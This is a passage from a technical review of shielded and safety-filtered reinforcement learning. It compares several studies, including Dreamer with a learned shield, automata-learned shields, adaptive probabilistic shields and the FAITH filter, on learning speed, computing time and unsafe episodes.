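The agent then has to discover that the action has become available. Suppose it has learned a detour worth 80, while the newly opened shortcut is worth 90 but still has its initial estimate of 0. With a step size of 0.1, Q-learning needs 21 tries before the estimate for the shortcut passes 80. At one random try per 100 visits, those tries take another 2,100 visits. When an update instead blocks a route the agent relied on, the learned values along that route are now too high, and Q-learning corrects them one step at a time.

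One remedy is to give the policy the layer's current estimates. Kwon and colleagues' model describes the robot's motion with a short list of numbers, which it recalculates from recent transitions, and the policy receives the same numbers as an input. When the model's estimate of friction changes, the policy can adjust to it.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* instead limits the changes to its shield. The shield narrows its bounds on unknown quantities as data arrive, and each update uses up part of a fixed allowance for the risk of error. When the agent trains in a single environment, the bounds stop changing once the allowance runs out. When the environment differs between episodes, the shield resets each episode, so the agent meets the same kind of change every time and can learn to expect it. The risk then adds up across episodes, so an allowance of one in a million per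 episode becomes 1% over 10,000 episodes.

### The first learned shields

In three studies from 2021 and 2022, agents learned a shield from their own experience. The learning curves in all three include the data used to learn the shield, but their horizontal axes show different quantities.

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, added a shield to Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it. Before each action in a grid world, the shield simulated 20 short futures and overrode the action if too many of them looked unsafe. An untrained shield might label every state unsafe, which would stop the agent from exploring and the model from improving, so the researchers introduced the shield gradually. It was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode up to episode 20, every second episode up to episode 30, and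 every episode after that.

Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more than agents with the shield on from the start. Every episode lasted 500 steps, so the advantage holds per step as well. However, this comparison shows only that a gradual start beats an abrupt one. Against Dreamer without a shield, the results after equal numbers of steps were mixed:

| Task | Test reward with the shield | Test reward without it |
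|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed map | 15,067 | 13,148 |
| Grid world, changing maps | 8,084 | 6,825 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 8.57 | 10.76 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 8.10 | 6.63 |

Only the difference on the fixed map is large compared with the reported spread. The shield was also on during the tests, so the figures include its direct help. He et al. report no computing times, but in the grid world the shield had to simulate at least 40 steps for each real one.

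He et al. also tested an exact shield with access to the simulator's program. On the fixed map, agents with this shield never entered an unsafe square, but they earned less reward (12,468) than agents with the learned shield. The researchers suggest that Dreamer's model had trouble representing squares the agent had never visited.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds its shield with automata learning, which infers a finite model from recorded sequences of actions and outcomes. The algorithm arranges all the sequences in a tree and merges two points of the tree if no record contradicts treating them as the same state. Merging lets the shield generalise. For example, if a drone hits a wall by flying north from one spot, the shield can also block north at a similar spot the drone has never tried.

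Early in training, the standard algorithm has few records that could contradict a merge, so it merges too much and the shield blocks safe actions. The researchers required a long enough stretch of matching records before each merge and made the shield permit any action it had no data about.

They trained agents 30 times on each of seven tasks, for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, and measured the best controller found so far against episodes, steps and clock time. By episodes, shielded agents were sometimes faster. By steps, they usually needed about as many as unshielded agents and sometimes more, because the shield prevented early failures and so made episodes longer. By the clock, they were usually much slower:

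| Task | Minutes without the shield | Minutes with it | Best reward without | Best reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 31 | 101 | 919 | 922 |
| Two robots on a grid | 3 | 76 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | 6 | 14 | −69.1 | −65.9 |
| Taxi | 6 | 10 | −147.6 | −92.9 |
| Self-driving car | 14 | 168 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Sidewalk | 13 | 107 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | 128 | 209 | 376 | 622 |

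After the same number of steps, shielded agents still had better controllers in taxi and car racing, so the shield did save steps there when the threshold was high enough. On the grid and the sidewalk, it made the final controllers worse, and Waga and colleagues think its generalisations blocked useful exploration. They chose the learning settings for unshielded agents, which favoured the baseline. The shield reliably reduced the number of unsafe episodes, but whether it saved steps depended on the task, and it did not speed up learning in wall-clock time.

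*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to environments with random outcomes. A Q-learning agent crossed slippery grids with pits. Every 1,000 episodes, a program learned a new model from all the data so far and calculated a new shield. The first 1,000 episodes had no shield.

On the smallest grids, the shield made no difference. On a medium-sized grid where the route zigzagged between pits, shielded agents reached an average return above zero after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for unshielded agents. On the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reached the goal in every run after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not reach it consistently after 30,000. In a third family of grids, where the pits were further from the best route, the shield made little difference at any size.

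The saving on the medium-sized grid might disappear if training were measured in steps instead of episodes. An episode ends when the agent falls into a pit but can otherwise last 200 steps, so shielded episodes may be longer. If they were 50% longer on average, 10,000 of them would contain as many steps as 15,000 unshielded ones. The shielded agents also kept their shield during the tests, while the other agents were tested without one.

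Built-in knowledge may also explain part of the gap. The agent received only its coordinates, so it had to learn about each tile separately. The shield's model received the type of terrain and the position of neighbouring pits, so it could apply what happened on one tile to all similar tiles. Tappler and colleagues found that the shield helped most where its model was much smaller than the grid, which fits this explanation. They report no computing times for learning the models.

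### Rebuilding the shield every thousand episodes

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of a changing layer more directly. The program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates the probabilities from the agent's episodes and, by default, recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

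In three of the five tasks, reward dropped when the shield was first updated. Until then, nearly every action had looked too risky, so the shield had only been choosing among the least risky ones. The updated shield was very different, and the agent, in the paper's words, "effectively experiences a different environment". Reward recovered as the policy adapted.

How often to update turned out to matter a great deal, but in different directions. These are the final rewards in the three tasks with the drop:

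| Episodes between updates | Passing a predator | Avoiding sinkholes | Flying near a gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7 | 78.7 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 57.1 | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 6.1 | 57.9 | 12.9 |

Frequent updates probably hurt in two of the tasks because the early shields rested on little data and confined the agent to the first route that seemed safe. The paper describes this in a task with aircraft, where the shield kept the agent on a familiar route even though a safer one might have existed. To counter this, the agent ignores the shield when it explores, on 5% of steps. Agents that had to explore within the shield missed better routes in the predator and gravity tasks. However, ignoring the shield leaves the random actions, which are among the most dangerous, unprotected.

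The gravity task also gives an estimate of how much reward is lost when the layer has to be learned. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities from the start finished with a reward of 19.9 and violated safety in 4.5% of episodes. With the learned shield and the default updates, the reward was 8.3 and the violation rate 3.9%. Both shields used the same method of calculation, so most of the lost reward comes from having to learn the probabilities. The unshielded agent earned 30.4 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes, despite the penalty for crashing.

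These curves include all the samples the method used, but the map of possible transitions was provided in advance. The paper describes the updates as the most computationally demanding operation in its method but reports no computing times. Its results are much stronger evidence about safety than about learning speed.

### Learning the filter and the policy together

*FAITH*, from October 2026, replaces sudden updates with a gradual change. It trains four neural networks at once:

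- A safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
- A backup policy looks for the actions with the lowest predicted harm.
- A filter network takes the proposed action and outputs a corrected one.
- The task policy learns with PPO from the ordinary reward, with every action going through the filter.

The filter minimises

‖executed − proposed‖² + λ · max { 0, predicted harm + margin }

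The filter changes almost nothing at the start of training. λ then rises, giving safety more weight as the critic becomes more accurate. This serves the same purpose as He and colleagues' schedule, without switching the layer on and off. The filter also stays fixed during each PPO update, so each batch comes from a single filtered environment.

Most environment steps train both the task policy and the filter, because the filter's networks learn from the task policy's data through a replay buffer. But the backup policy sometimes takes control so that the critic can learn what the backup policy's actions lead to. Those steps go into the replay buffer but never into the PPO update, so they are extra steps that only the safety layer needs. If they made up 20% of the total, an agent that needed a million steps of PPO data would use 1.25 million steps.

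An ablation on a car-driving version of the Circle task tested what these choices contribute. Each row is an average over three seeds, after up to 2,000 rounds of training:

| Training | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and policy together | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy with the finished filter, held fixed | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy not trained through the filter | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| No steps by the backup policy | 18.2 | 97.7% |

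In the second row, a new agent that had the finished filter from the start did not end up with a higher return than the agent that trained while the filter was changing. The same was true in a simpler task with a single moving point. This suggests that the shifting environment created by a changing filter did no lasting damage. It may still have delayed learning, since both agents could have reached the same level at different times.

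The third row is a fairer test of training with a layer than most, because both policies were evaluated with the filter on. The policy trained through the filter earned about twice as much as the other. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because there were three seeds and the weaker policy had a standard deviation of 5.2.

*FAITH* reports results only for finished controllers, so it does not show whether its filter saves steps. It gives no learning curves, training times or step total that includes the backup policy's steps. Its only speed measurement is that the trained filter ran 18 times faster than a search through 1,025 candidate actions. The backup steps probably do not explain the high return, which was nearly as high without them. A researcher could measure learning speed by plotting the first two rows against all environment steps, alongside an ordinary PPO agent that gets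 the finished filter only during testing. The gap between the first two curves would show how much learning the filter during training delays the agent, and the number of steps used to train the finished filter would be L in the break-even calculation.
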